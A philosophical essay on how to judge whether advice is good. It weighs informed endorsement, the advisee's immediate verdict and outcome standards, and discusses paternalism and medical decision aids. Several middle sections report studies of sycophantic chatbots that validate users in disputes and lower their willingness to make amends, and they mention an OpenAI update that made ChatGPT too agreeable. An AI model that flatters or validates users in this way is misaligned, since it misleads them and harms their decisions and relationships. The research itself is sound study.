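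Even after these replies, Sobel and Rosati have a serious objection to defining a person's whole good by what an all-knowing self would want. The objection is weaker against using informed endorsement to judge advice, because most advice concerns much smaller differences than those between whole lives. People can find out whether they would endorse refinancing a loan or having a mole checked without living several lives. The objection is stronger when someone asks whether to have a child or enter a monastery, since either choice may change the person who would later judge it. An adviser can describe what is known about each path, but there may be no recommendation that the advisee's informed self would clearly endorse.

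### Whether the informed self has authority

Even if an informed version of me is possible, I may wonder why I should listen to that version. In Rosati's example, as Norlin describes it, a person freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no need to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate recommends it.

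Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their motives. The tactless woman may feel little when a friend winces, but she may still want to be a good friend. Advice to be gentler then appeals to something she already cares about. If she has no such ideal, and would not acquire one by learning more about how friendships work, the case for the advice has to rest on the good of her friends.

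Shemmer also objects that an informed self may not want what is best for the actual one. John's desire for his neighbour to clean their shared path more often is evidence of John's interests, not the neighbour's. Similarly, if my informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for me, we should suspect him of being unkind. Requiring him to be benevolent seems natural, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for someone.

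Shemmer tries a requirement that doesn't mention the person's good. The informed self must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to the actual person or to somebody that person reasonably trusts. Suppose my informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. He may sincerely want me to convert too, but he can't show me why I should, so his wish doesn't make conversion good advice for me. Shemmer is dissatisfied with the resulting account because it falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. The requirement is more appealing as a condition on advice, because the advisee still has to make the decision, and "you would agree if you were somebody else" gives them no reasons to weigh.

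Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account is either circular or unable to guide the person it is about. David, another unhappy traveller, feels like turning on the radio, although there is only dull news on and there is a music festival near his apartment. If we can tell that an ideal David would want him to go to the festival only by already knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we rely on David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and we miss people who would love music if they heard it. If we rely on what an ideal David would love, the actual David may feel nothing for music and see no reason to go.

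Sobel's work suggests a reply to the last of these. If I would enjoy butter pecan ice cream once I tried it, then it suits me, even though I don't want any now. Visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants for the same reason, and don't find it strange that the answer might give them a new desire. David's friend could advise him without a theory of intrinsic value, by suggesting that he go for half an hour and leave if he is bored.

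### Limiting the facts

*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy's suggestion that theories requiring less than full information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Sobel notes that Williams already requires only the absence of false beliefs, and that David Lewis requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. According to Norlin, Rosati herself describes ordinary good conditions for judgement as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

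Don Loeb objects to this retreat because, if only the science of the day counts, what is good for people changes whenever the science does. Suppose researchers discover that a popular drug slowly damages the kidneys. The drug was already bad for the patients who took it before the discovery.

Loeb is right about what was good for the patients, but the advice to take the drug may still have been good, because the patients would have endorsed it if they had known everything anyone could have known at the time.

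Full information would be the wrong standard for advice even if an all-knowing adviser were possible. By that standard, finding out first is always bad advice, even for people who have something to find out. If Ana already knew whether her bakery would find customers, she would have no use for a market stall. But because nobody knows, the stall is the best advice anyone could give her on money alone.

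A more workable version is that advice is good if the advisee would want to follow it after understanding the facts that someone could reasonably have found in time and that might change the choice. Ana needs to know the odds, the possible losses and the cost of the stall, but not how it feels to be every other baker in town. She might also spend a few early mornings in a working bakery, since she could know that bakers start at three without understanding what that is like in February.

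Advisers need to be careful about what they make vivid. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that giving it to a malaria charity would be expected to save several lives. He would choose the donation if he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means. That may well be the better-informed choice. But to learn what Denny would endorse after seeing both options clearly, the adviser should also let him imagine the years of music. Making only one option vivid may produce agreement without showing what he would have endorsed.

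Limiting the facts doesn't remove a practical difficulty, which *Good advice and rational action* (2000), by Eric Wiland, raises against Smith. People can't find out directly what their fully rational selves would say, and they take advice only from other people. Those people may also bring their own standards, as Andreou warned. So advisers can aim for informed endorsement, but they have to estimate whether their advice would receive it.

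A method for discovering someone's good only has to be accurate enough to be useful, while a definition of it has to be correct in every case. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes this point about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew and understood more. The essay considers simulating several informed versions of a person and letting them vote and trade. A human adviser can do something similar by asking whether the advisee would still think a recommendation was right in a more cautious mood or at a different age.

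### Measuring informed choices in medicine

Medicine has gone furthest in making this standard measurable. In the 1960s, Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford helped to found decision analysis, in which a good decision is one that someone made well with what they knew. The criteria are whether the person had real alternatives and reliable information, knew what they wanted, and chose accordingly. Health researchers often reduce these criteria to whether the patient understood the important facts and whether the treatment matched what mattered to them.

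A researcher might give the patients with slipped discs a short quiz about the operation and ask them to score, from 0 to 10, how important quick relief and avoiding surgery are to them. If the office worker passes the quiz, scores quick relief 3 and avoiding surgery 9, and then has the operation, the choice was informed but didn't fit the patient's values. If the dancer believes surgery carries no risk, his choice was uninformed, even if he is delighted with it. The researcher can make both judgements without knowing how the operation went.

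Glyn Elwyn and Talya Miron-Shatz, in *Deliberation before Determination* (2010), agree that outcomes are a poor test of a patient's decision, because chance plays such a large part in what happens to any one person. They are also wary of the usual alternatives. Patients who are asked about regret or satisfaction after a decision may be influenced by its results. A knowledge quiz lets experts dictate what each patient ought to know, although a patient may need only a few facts to choose sensibly. They would rather assess the deliberation before the choice, including whether patients feel they know enough and whether they have imagined how they would feel about each option.

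Their criticism of quizzes is fair, but feeling that you know enough is a weak safeguard on its own. The dancer who thinks surgery always ends careers may feel very well informed. A better test would combine questions about a few facts that could change the decision with the patient's own account of what matters. Railton saw a further problem, which is that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. A patient who has never compared quick relief with avoiding surgery may form a view while answering the questions.

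The best evidence that people can be helped to meet this standard comes from trials of decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help patients work out what matters to them. A systematic review for Cochrane by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), included 209 studies with 107,698 participants.

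| Compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Informed choices that matched the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Knowledge, on a 100-point scale | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) |
| Leaving the decision to others | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) |
| Regret about the decision, on a 100-point scale | no clear difference (−3.1 to 0.6) |

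If 30 in 100 patients would make an informed choice that fits their values without an aid, the first figure implies that about 52 would do so with one. This is a large improvement, and it takes little of a doctor's time. Consultations lasted about a minute and a half longer when patients used an aid during them.

However, only 21 of the studies contributed to that first figure, while more than 100 measured knowledge. Knowing more is easier to test than choosing in line with your values, and is less valuable if the choice stays the same. The aids also improved choices by the standard of informed endorsement but did not clearly change how much patients later regretted them, which shows that the two standards can give different results in practice.

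Decision aids usually don't tell patients what to do, so the trials can't show that doctors who recommend a treatment are good at predicting what their patients would endorse. Researchers could test this by recording a doctor's recommendation, giving the patient a good decision aid, and seeing whether the informed patient agrees.

### What AI companies have written down

Some AI companies now describe good advice in similar terms. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. It tells Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It also treats as very important whether people who rely on Claude would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, two users may be equally pleased when the code Claude wrote for them runs, but one who just needed a working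 program may be happy never to learn how to write it, while one who has said they want to become a better programmer may not.

In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It also acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, likewise tell the assistant to help users rather than flatter them or always agree.

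These documents set goals but don't show how often the models meet them. The goals are also harder to apply than they look. The August post said that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Many people would endorse that on reflection, especially if the model has heard only one side of a single argument. But a woman who has weighed the same pros and cons for a year, and whose friends are too polite to say what they think, might on reflection want a plain opinion.

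## The case for accepting the advisee's immediate verdict

The easiest way to find out whether that woman wanted a plain opinion is to ask her. She knows how long she has been thinking about leaving, what her friends have said and which parts of the story she left out.

Advisers never learn many of the facts that determine whether advice suits a person. A man asking about care for his elderly father might reject a good nursing home because his father spent part of his childhood in an institution. He may not want to explain this to a stranger, but his rejection still reflects it.

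The immediate verdict is also easy to collect, because people can observe it instead of guessing what an informed advisee would say or waiting weeks for results. It doesn't require a theory of the good life either. Ana can give the advice four stars even if philosophers disagree about whether she is better off tired and fulfilled.

Another argument is that advisees have standing to judge advice about their own lives, so it seems presumptuous for anyone else to overrule them when they say it helped. But a patient has the right to refuse a statin and can still be wrong about what statins do. His right to decide doesn't make him a reliable judge of the advice. Anyone who thinks it does needs a further argument, and the economist Robert Sugden has come closest to providing one.

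### Sugden's responsible agent

In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends markets without assuming that people choose consistently. He restates and defends the argument in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*.

Sugden criticizes a popular way of correcting people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" famous, want to make people better off by those people's own standards. In practice, they judge those standards by what people would choose with full information, attention and self-control. Sugden objects that they imagine a rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and he knows of no psychological evidence for one. What people want changes with the setting, and so does their sense of what matters in life. Even if we removed all their errors, we might not find a settled preference.

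Sugden discusses an experiment in which some people valued the same investment differently under two descriptions. For example, we could describe $1,000 as growing at 7% a year for 20 years, or as becoming about $3,870. For anyone who didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation under the second description as correct. Sugden replies that the descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. This is a problem for informed endorsement, though an adviser could reduce it by showing people both descriptions together. It is also a problem for the immediate verdict, because people may rate the same advice differently when the adviser words it differently.

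Sugden would replace the rational agent with a responsible one, an idea he had already used in *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010). Responsible agents regard their past, present and future actions as their own, even if those actions are inconsistent. Suppose Tom buys a kayak in June and sells it at a loss in November. He doesn't have to decide whether he was mistaken in June or in November. He is glad he could do what he wanted both times.

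This leads to Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, according to which it is in each person's interest to have more options, whatever they turn out to want. We can apply it to Tom without working out his true preferences.

### From markets to advice

Sugden's argument supports an advisee's right to refuse. An advisee can reject a recommendation without giving reasons, just as a shopper can leave without buying a kayak and without explaining why.

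Sugden's criterion gives much less support to the advisee's rating, because it measures people's options, not how pleased they are with them. Sugden imagines a financial adviser who tells a 30-year-old that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal. She can say this without knowing whether he will eventually spend the money on a cruise, on care or on stray dogs. But suppose she talks him into a plan with high fees. He will have fewer options at 70, so he is worse off by Sugden's criterion, even if he left her office delighted. Applied to advice, the criterion is a kind of outcome standard that measures options instead of well-being.

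Sugden does allow others to correct people's errors, provided those people acknowledge them. Most of us would admit that we don't read the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. But car buyers may believe they have already taken fuel costs into account. If so, Sugden thinks nobody can justify fuel-efficiency rules to them as a correction of their mistakes.

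People who ask for advice have often already made this kind of acknowledgement. If I ask a surveyor whether anything is wrong with a house, I admit that it may have faults I can't see, so my relief at hearing that it has none is not evidence of its condition.

Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about people who recognise their own lack of self-control and would like fewer options. Much advice is for these people, such as smokers trying to stop. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) consider his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

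So Sugden gives advisees good protection against someone who claims to speak for their inner rational selves, but he doesn't show that their ratings measure how good the advice was. Whether they do depends on what people respond to when they rate it.

### Approval and flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute, without knowing that readers of a Reddit forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum.

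In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

| Approving reply compared with disapproving reply | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
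|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9–15% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | 13% higher (first experiment) | 13% higher |

In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted the Reddit forum's consensus. The forum can misjudge a dispute, but its judgment is independent of the person rating the advice. The third experiment had no independent judgment of the participants' conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right, with nothing to apologise for. Still, the researchers had fixed each chatbot's opinion before the participant typed anything, so participants were rating it higher for taking their side.

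These experiments may exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to honesty. They had no neutral adviser, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A chatbot instructed to find participants unjustified is much harder to like than a friend who listens and then mentions how the other person might have felt.

People seem to distinguish comfort from usefulness when researchers ask about them separately, a difference that a single thumbs-up would not show. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful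 advice.

People also want agreement only up to a point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot received higher average satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26) than either sycophantic version. The objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence for the advisee's verdict. They gave 1,500 people choices about matters like investing money and sharing it with others, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. People's accuracy also improved on tasks with a correct answer.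 Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Here the users' verdict favoured the better adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from what a chatbot tells them and discount the flattery they have come to expect. Flattery may be harder to discount in a quarrel, where it concerns your own character, than in a choice between investments.

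These results are consistent if people's ratings peak at roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary chatbots already provide. Ratings would then discourage gross flattery but also penalise an adviser for disagreeing when necessary.

### Longer advice and more trusted advisers

Things other than flattery can also raise a rating. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, studied advice whose benefits they could measure. In one experiment, 100 people played six rounds of a game in which they looked for words in a grid of letters, then wrote tips for future players. Another 2,085 people played the same game, some with tips from a randomly chosen adviser and some without.

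The tips helped, but those from the best players helped no more than the rest. People who used the best players' tips still believed those tips had helped more, although nobody had told them how well their adviser played. A similar study with darts had similar results.

To find out why, the researchers had two assistants score the tips for seven properties, including how articulate and authoritative they were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the tips were. That number didn't predict how much the tips helped. Trying the advice didn't correct the mistake, perhaps because each player saw only one person's tips and couldn't compare them with anyone else's.

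In *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, Young (2022) points out that the players had little time to absorb a long list of advice, which might have helped them later. The experiments also tested advice on how to do something, whereas a billionaire may be bad at teaching people to invest but still know which shares to buy.

Length may also have affected the ratings of self-discipline advice that Kumar and colleagues collected. In their first experiment, the 161 raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted comments on a Reddit forum, and preferred those comments to slightly less popular ones. The raters' agreement with the forum's voters shows that people have similar tastes in advice, but not that the advice worked.

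The second experiment included two AI revisions of each top-voted comment. One model looked for gaps in the comment and filled them, which increased the average length from 113 words to 317. Another made the improvements earlier raters had asked for and kept the comment to about 120 words. Yet new raters ranked the short revision last and the long one best overall. The long revisions may have contained better advice, but Levari and his colleagues' results are a reason to doubt it.

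*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without a discussion.

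| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed what the advisee was doing | 87% | 47% | – |
| Rated quality of the advice (same scale) | 3.72 | 2.63 | – |
| Rated trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in ratings are large, but the differences in donations could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect on donations, and its results are compatible with the AI having lowered them by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

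There was no correct amount to donate, so the experiment can't show which advice was better. The AI may have deserved its higher ratings, since it gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions more often than the human advisers, who were strangers taking part in the same study. People apparently cared more about whether an adviser made sense than whether it agreed with them. The rated quality of the advice had correlations of 0.63 for the AI and 0.67 for the humans with how rational the adviser seemed, but only 0.25 and 0.32 with perceived agreement.

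But the advisees may not have known how far the AI had moved towards their views. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named a figure, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

### What an advisee can judge on the spot

A rating is evidence about a quality of advice only if people rate advice with that quality differently from advice without it. Suppose Priya wants an exercise plan and says that she has no gym nearby and a bad knee. Half of the plans that people like her receive need a gym. These clients give five stars to 70% of the plans they can do at home but only 10% of those that need a gym. A five-star rating is therefore strong evidence that a client can do the plan at home, because it raises the probability from 50% to 0.7/(0.7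 + 0.1), or 87.5%.

Now suppose that half of the plans, with or without a gym, include an exercise that will slowly damage the knee. Clients can't tell which plans these are, so they give five stars to 40% of the harmful plans and 40% of the harmless ones. Half of the five-star plans are then harmful, the same share as among all the plans.

Advisees can immediately judge the relevance and tone of advice and its fit with their stated constraints, because they know what they asked for and can see what they got. They can usually judge its clarity too, although people sometimes feel sure that they have understood a dose and then take the wrong one. They can't immediately judge whether the advice is right about facts they lack, and those facts are often why they asked.

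Ratings of real conversations suggest a similar division. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions more favourably than average. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a distorted picture of reality, but well below average when the distortion had affected their value judgements or actions. One explanation is that people can notice that they regret an action, but a false belief feels true to them.

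### Better information instead of a different judge

Defenders of the immediate verdict can accept all this and still hold that the advisee should judge the advice. If Priya doesn't know that an exercise will hurt her knee, someone should tell her and then ask her again. Her mistake came from a missing fact, so it doesn't entitle anyone else to decide for her.

Sugden's view is similar. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. He allows that correcting this kind of mistake may be unobjectionable. Norma only has to look in the box, and then she can choose for herself.

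The reply works well when the missing information is specific and the advisee can use it, as with patients who used decision aids. It works less well when people learn only that their adviser may be biased. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The strongest banner warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and that such validation had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

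That banner slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its replies. The rating fell by 0.14 standard deviations. But no banner reliably made people more willing to make amends or less certain that they were in the right, which was the opinion the chatbot had encouraged.

A defender can fairly say that the banner gave people the wrong information, since it described the chatbot and not the quarrel. In the earlier experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Someone who learns that her sister cried after their phone call has a reason to think again, which a general warning doesn't give her. A better test of the defender's reply would let people hear the other side before they rate the advice.

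Even then, somebody has to choose which information to provide, because advisees can't ask for facts they don't know they are missing. If the adviser chooses, the rating depends on the adviser's honesty and competence, which it is partly meant to measure. An independent second opinion is safer. Ana might lower her rating of adviser A by a star after hearing from adviser B, and a house buyer might reconsider the first surveyor after hearing from a second.

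By this point the verdict is close to informed endorsement, with the advantage that nobody has to guess at it, because the advisee has given it. But getting it now takes more time and money. A second survey is worth paying for before buying a house, though hardly anyone will seek a second opinion on a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question.

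## Whether judging by outcomes is paternalistic

Suppose a man takes in his ailing mother on a chatbot's advice. Three weeks later he is tired and anxious, but he thinks taking her in is the best thing he has ever done. The advice would count as a failure on questionnaires about mood and sleep, like those in the UK trial of personal advice from AI.

Cases like this are why the outcome standard can be called paternalistic. Whoever judges the outcomes must decide which ones count and how much, and may substitute their own values for the advisee's.

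### A singer chooses a treatment

Ruth is 68, has cancer of the voice box and has sung in choirs all her life. Suppose patients like her live another eight years on average if surgeons remove the voice box, and another six with radiotherapy, which would probably spare her voice. When her doctor asks her to compare the two, she says a year without her voice would be worth half as much as a year with it.

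If a year without her voice is worth w of a year with it, surgery gives her the equivalent of 8w years with her voice and radiotherapy gives her 6. Surgery is therefore better for her only if w is above 0.75.

Ruth answers 0.5 partly because she mistakenly imagines total silence. Many people learn to speak again after this operation, though not necessarily to sing. She meets two of them and raises her answer to 0.7.

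| Standard | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, counting only years of life | 8 | 6 | Surgery |
| Outcome, using an average patient's w of 0.85 | 6.8 | 6 | Surgery |
| Outcome, using Ruth's first answer of 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Radiotherapy |
| Informed endorsement, using her later answer of 0.7 | 5.6 | 6 | Radiotherapy |
| Immediate verdict, before she meets anyone | 2 stars | 5 stars | Radiotherapy |

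A doctor who recommended surgery based on the top two rows would be right about the cancer but would misjudge what matters to Ruth. The third row is also an outcome score, but it uses Ruth's weights and favours radiotherapy. The charge of paternalism therefore applies only to scorers who use somebody else's weights. If the two patients had raised Ruth's answer to 0.8, surgery would have been the better advice by her own values, at 6.4 to 6, even though she would have given the advice two stars on the day.

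Some people would refuse to name a weight. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, considers a Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion. Avoiding what he regards as an impure substance may matter more to him than going on living. If so, no number of extra years would make advice to accept the transfusion good by his values, and a scorer who insists on trading one against the other has misunderstood him.

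### Correcting means and replacing ends

An adviser who tells Ruth that she could learn to speak again is correcting a mistake about what surgery would do to her, but one who tells her that singing is no reason to give up two years of life is challenging what she wants.

Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, illustrates the difference with a man who is about to jump out of a window. If he expects to float to the ground, he is mistaken about the means to something he wants, and even a "weak" paternalist would hold him back. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's ends, would stop him. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), uses the gentler example of a GPS, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, to a destination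 the driver chooses.

Means and ends are harder to separate when people know the facts but weigh them strangely. Dworkin imagines a driver who knows the crash statistics but finds fastening a seat belt so inconvenient that he would rather take the risk. Assuming the driver's plans and commitments are otherwise ordinary, Dworkin thinks this weighing is irrational and expects we could find an inconsistency in it. He also predicts that after a bad accident the driver would admit that the belt had not been such a nuisance. That prediction may be true, but it makes a disagreement about values look like one about facts.

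Dworkin admits that he doesn't fasten his own seat belt either, even though he weighs the inconvenience as most people do and concludes that he should. A friend who nagged him about it would be serving his existing goals, whereas a friend who nagged the other driver would be urging that driver to adopt new ones.

An adviser can question a person's goal without appealing to an outside value. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person's present values are mistaken by a standard within her own point of view, or only by one wholly outside it. If Ruth has often said that she longs to see her granddaughter grow up, her doctor can ask whether she has taken that into account. If she says she has and still chooses radiotherapy, and the doctor replies that any sensible person would want the extra two years, the doctor is relying on an outside standard.

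### Advice that leaves the choice free

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic attack on paternalism, John Stuart Mill objected to compulsion. He thought the mistakes people make "against advice and warning" do less harm than letting others constrain them for their own good. He evidently expected people to go on receiving advice and ignoring some of it.

Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere will usually do so wrongly. This argument depends on the facts, and Mill himself allowed exceptions, including irrevocable decisions about a distant future. The second is that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if a different way would have turned out better.

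Mill's argument about knowledge is a good reason for scorers to ask Ruth how much she values her voice. His argument about independence is a reason to let her decide even if the doctor is right about what is good for her. Neither argument is a reason for the doctor to keep quiet about the extra two years.

Whether advice that the advisee can ignore can be paternalistic depends partly on the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person treats another paternalistically by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the interferer believes it will do them good. An honest recommendation that Ruth asked for and can decline doesn't meet these conditions. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, prefers a definition that Julian Le Grand and Bill New devised for governments. It counts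 an intervention as paternalistic if it is meant to make up for a failure in someone's judgement and to further that person's own good, even if it doesn't restrict anyone's choices. Much unrequested advice could therefore qualify.

By either definition, scoring advice is different from pressing someone to follow it. A researcher who notes that Ruth chose the option with the shorter life expectancy hasn't pressed her to do anything. A doctor who shares her values completely could still treat her paternalistically, for instance by never mentioning surgery for fear of upsetting her. But how we score advisers can affect how hard they press people to follow their advice. If a hospital pays doctors according to how long their patients live, a doctor gains by talking Ruth into surgery, however much singing means to her.

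George Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the speaker distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. Suppose Ruth has understood the figures and chosen radiotherapy, but her doctor explains them again at each appointment, slowly, with a diagram. Everything the doctor says is true, and the choice is still Ruth's, but she has good reason to feel insulted.

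Who gives the advice matters too. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai distinguishes an official saying that Americans should save more from your in-laws saying that you should. The official has not singled you out as bad with money. But Tsai also thinks that shared history, mutual trust and knowledge of each other can make interference acceptable between friends when it would be wrong between strangers. Ruth's oldest friend from the choir could probably raise the subject again even where her doctor should not.

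Other philosophers accept that persuasion can be disrespectful but disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will, which suggests that the persuader should stop when she asks. Bondy (2024) argues that such persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, interferes with the person's inquiry for the sake of what she ends up believing.

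Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that persuading people with genuine reasons can be wrong in the same ways as manipulation, for example by causing them to give some reasons too much or too little weight. A doctor could do this to Ruth by giving her six true facts about survival and none about singing. She could object to that even if she never felt talked down to.

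These arguments show that advice can be disrespectful even when the person is free to refuse it. But Tsai's conditions concern the adviser's attitude and conduct, so the arguments don't show that the outcome standard is at fault. A doctor who cared only about satisfaction scores could be just as condescending as one who cared about outcomes, so long as patients didn't notice.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

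Nudges are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding anything. In their book on nudges, Sunstein and Thaler aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Advisers might adopt the same aim, so it matters whether it is clear enough to follow. Sunstein and Sugden have argued at length about whether it is.

Sugden thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" can refer either to what people would choose if they made no errors or to what they already admit they want but fail to do. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. The guests were judging for themselves in the ordinary sense, and nobody had to imagine better-informed versions of them.

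Sugden doubts that most cases are like the cashews. He imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and knows what dieticians recommend, but usually chooses the cream cake at lunch. If we asked her why, she might say that she can't resist it, which would admit a failure. But she might also say that she loves sweet food and has no great wish to be very old, or that her grandparents were thin and died young anyway. Sugden guesses that answers like the last two would be more common. Some of them contain poor reasoning, but Jane doesn't think so, and an expert who corrects her is using the expert's judgement, not hers. He accuses Thaler and Sunstein of inferring from people's obesity that they must be reasoning badly.

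Sunstein replies that many cases are easy. Luke, for example, has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, and he is glad when his doctor texts him a reminder. Sunstein also says that the phrase is meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to clear him and Thaler of paternalism, since they accept a mild form of it.

Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the question covered every part of life and any problem, however small, and that it began by saying many people believe they have such an issue, which nudges respondents towards saying yes. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their accounts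 for a while, and users locked about 3,000 accounts each week.

That is about one account in 900 per week. The figure is evidence that some people want to be restrained, but it is a poor guide to how many would benefit, so it supports Sugden less than it seems to. Some users may have no self-control problem, and those with the worst self-control may be the least able to press the button.

The harder disagreement is about people whose judgement depends on how someone presents the choice. In Sunstein's example, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose by refusing, and Thomas agrees. If the doctor had instead advised against it, stressing what he could lose by going ahead, Thomas would have agreed with that too. He would be content either way, so we can't learn which advice to give by asking him afterwards whether he is better off.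 Sunstein concludes that somebody has to investigate directly which choice is better for Thomas's welfare. Thomas's own judgement still rules out any advice he would be unhappy to have taken.

Sugden doubts that we can rely on even this much. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that describes it the other way, and wish he had refused. If his judgement changes with the presentation, his doctor can't use it to decide which presentation to give. A settled preference underneath these changing judgements would solve the problem, but it would require the inner rational agent whose existence Sugden doubts.

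Sugden seems right that there may be no hidden rational Thomas to consult, but some advice to Thomas can still be better than other advice. If nine in ten patients with his condition recover without the operation, and the operation leaves many in lasting pain, a doctor should say so and advise against it. It is harder to judge advice when a treatment has mixed results, such as less pain but a higher risk of dying. The doctor then needs to know how much weight to give each result, and if Thomas can't say, the doctor may use their own weights.

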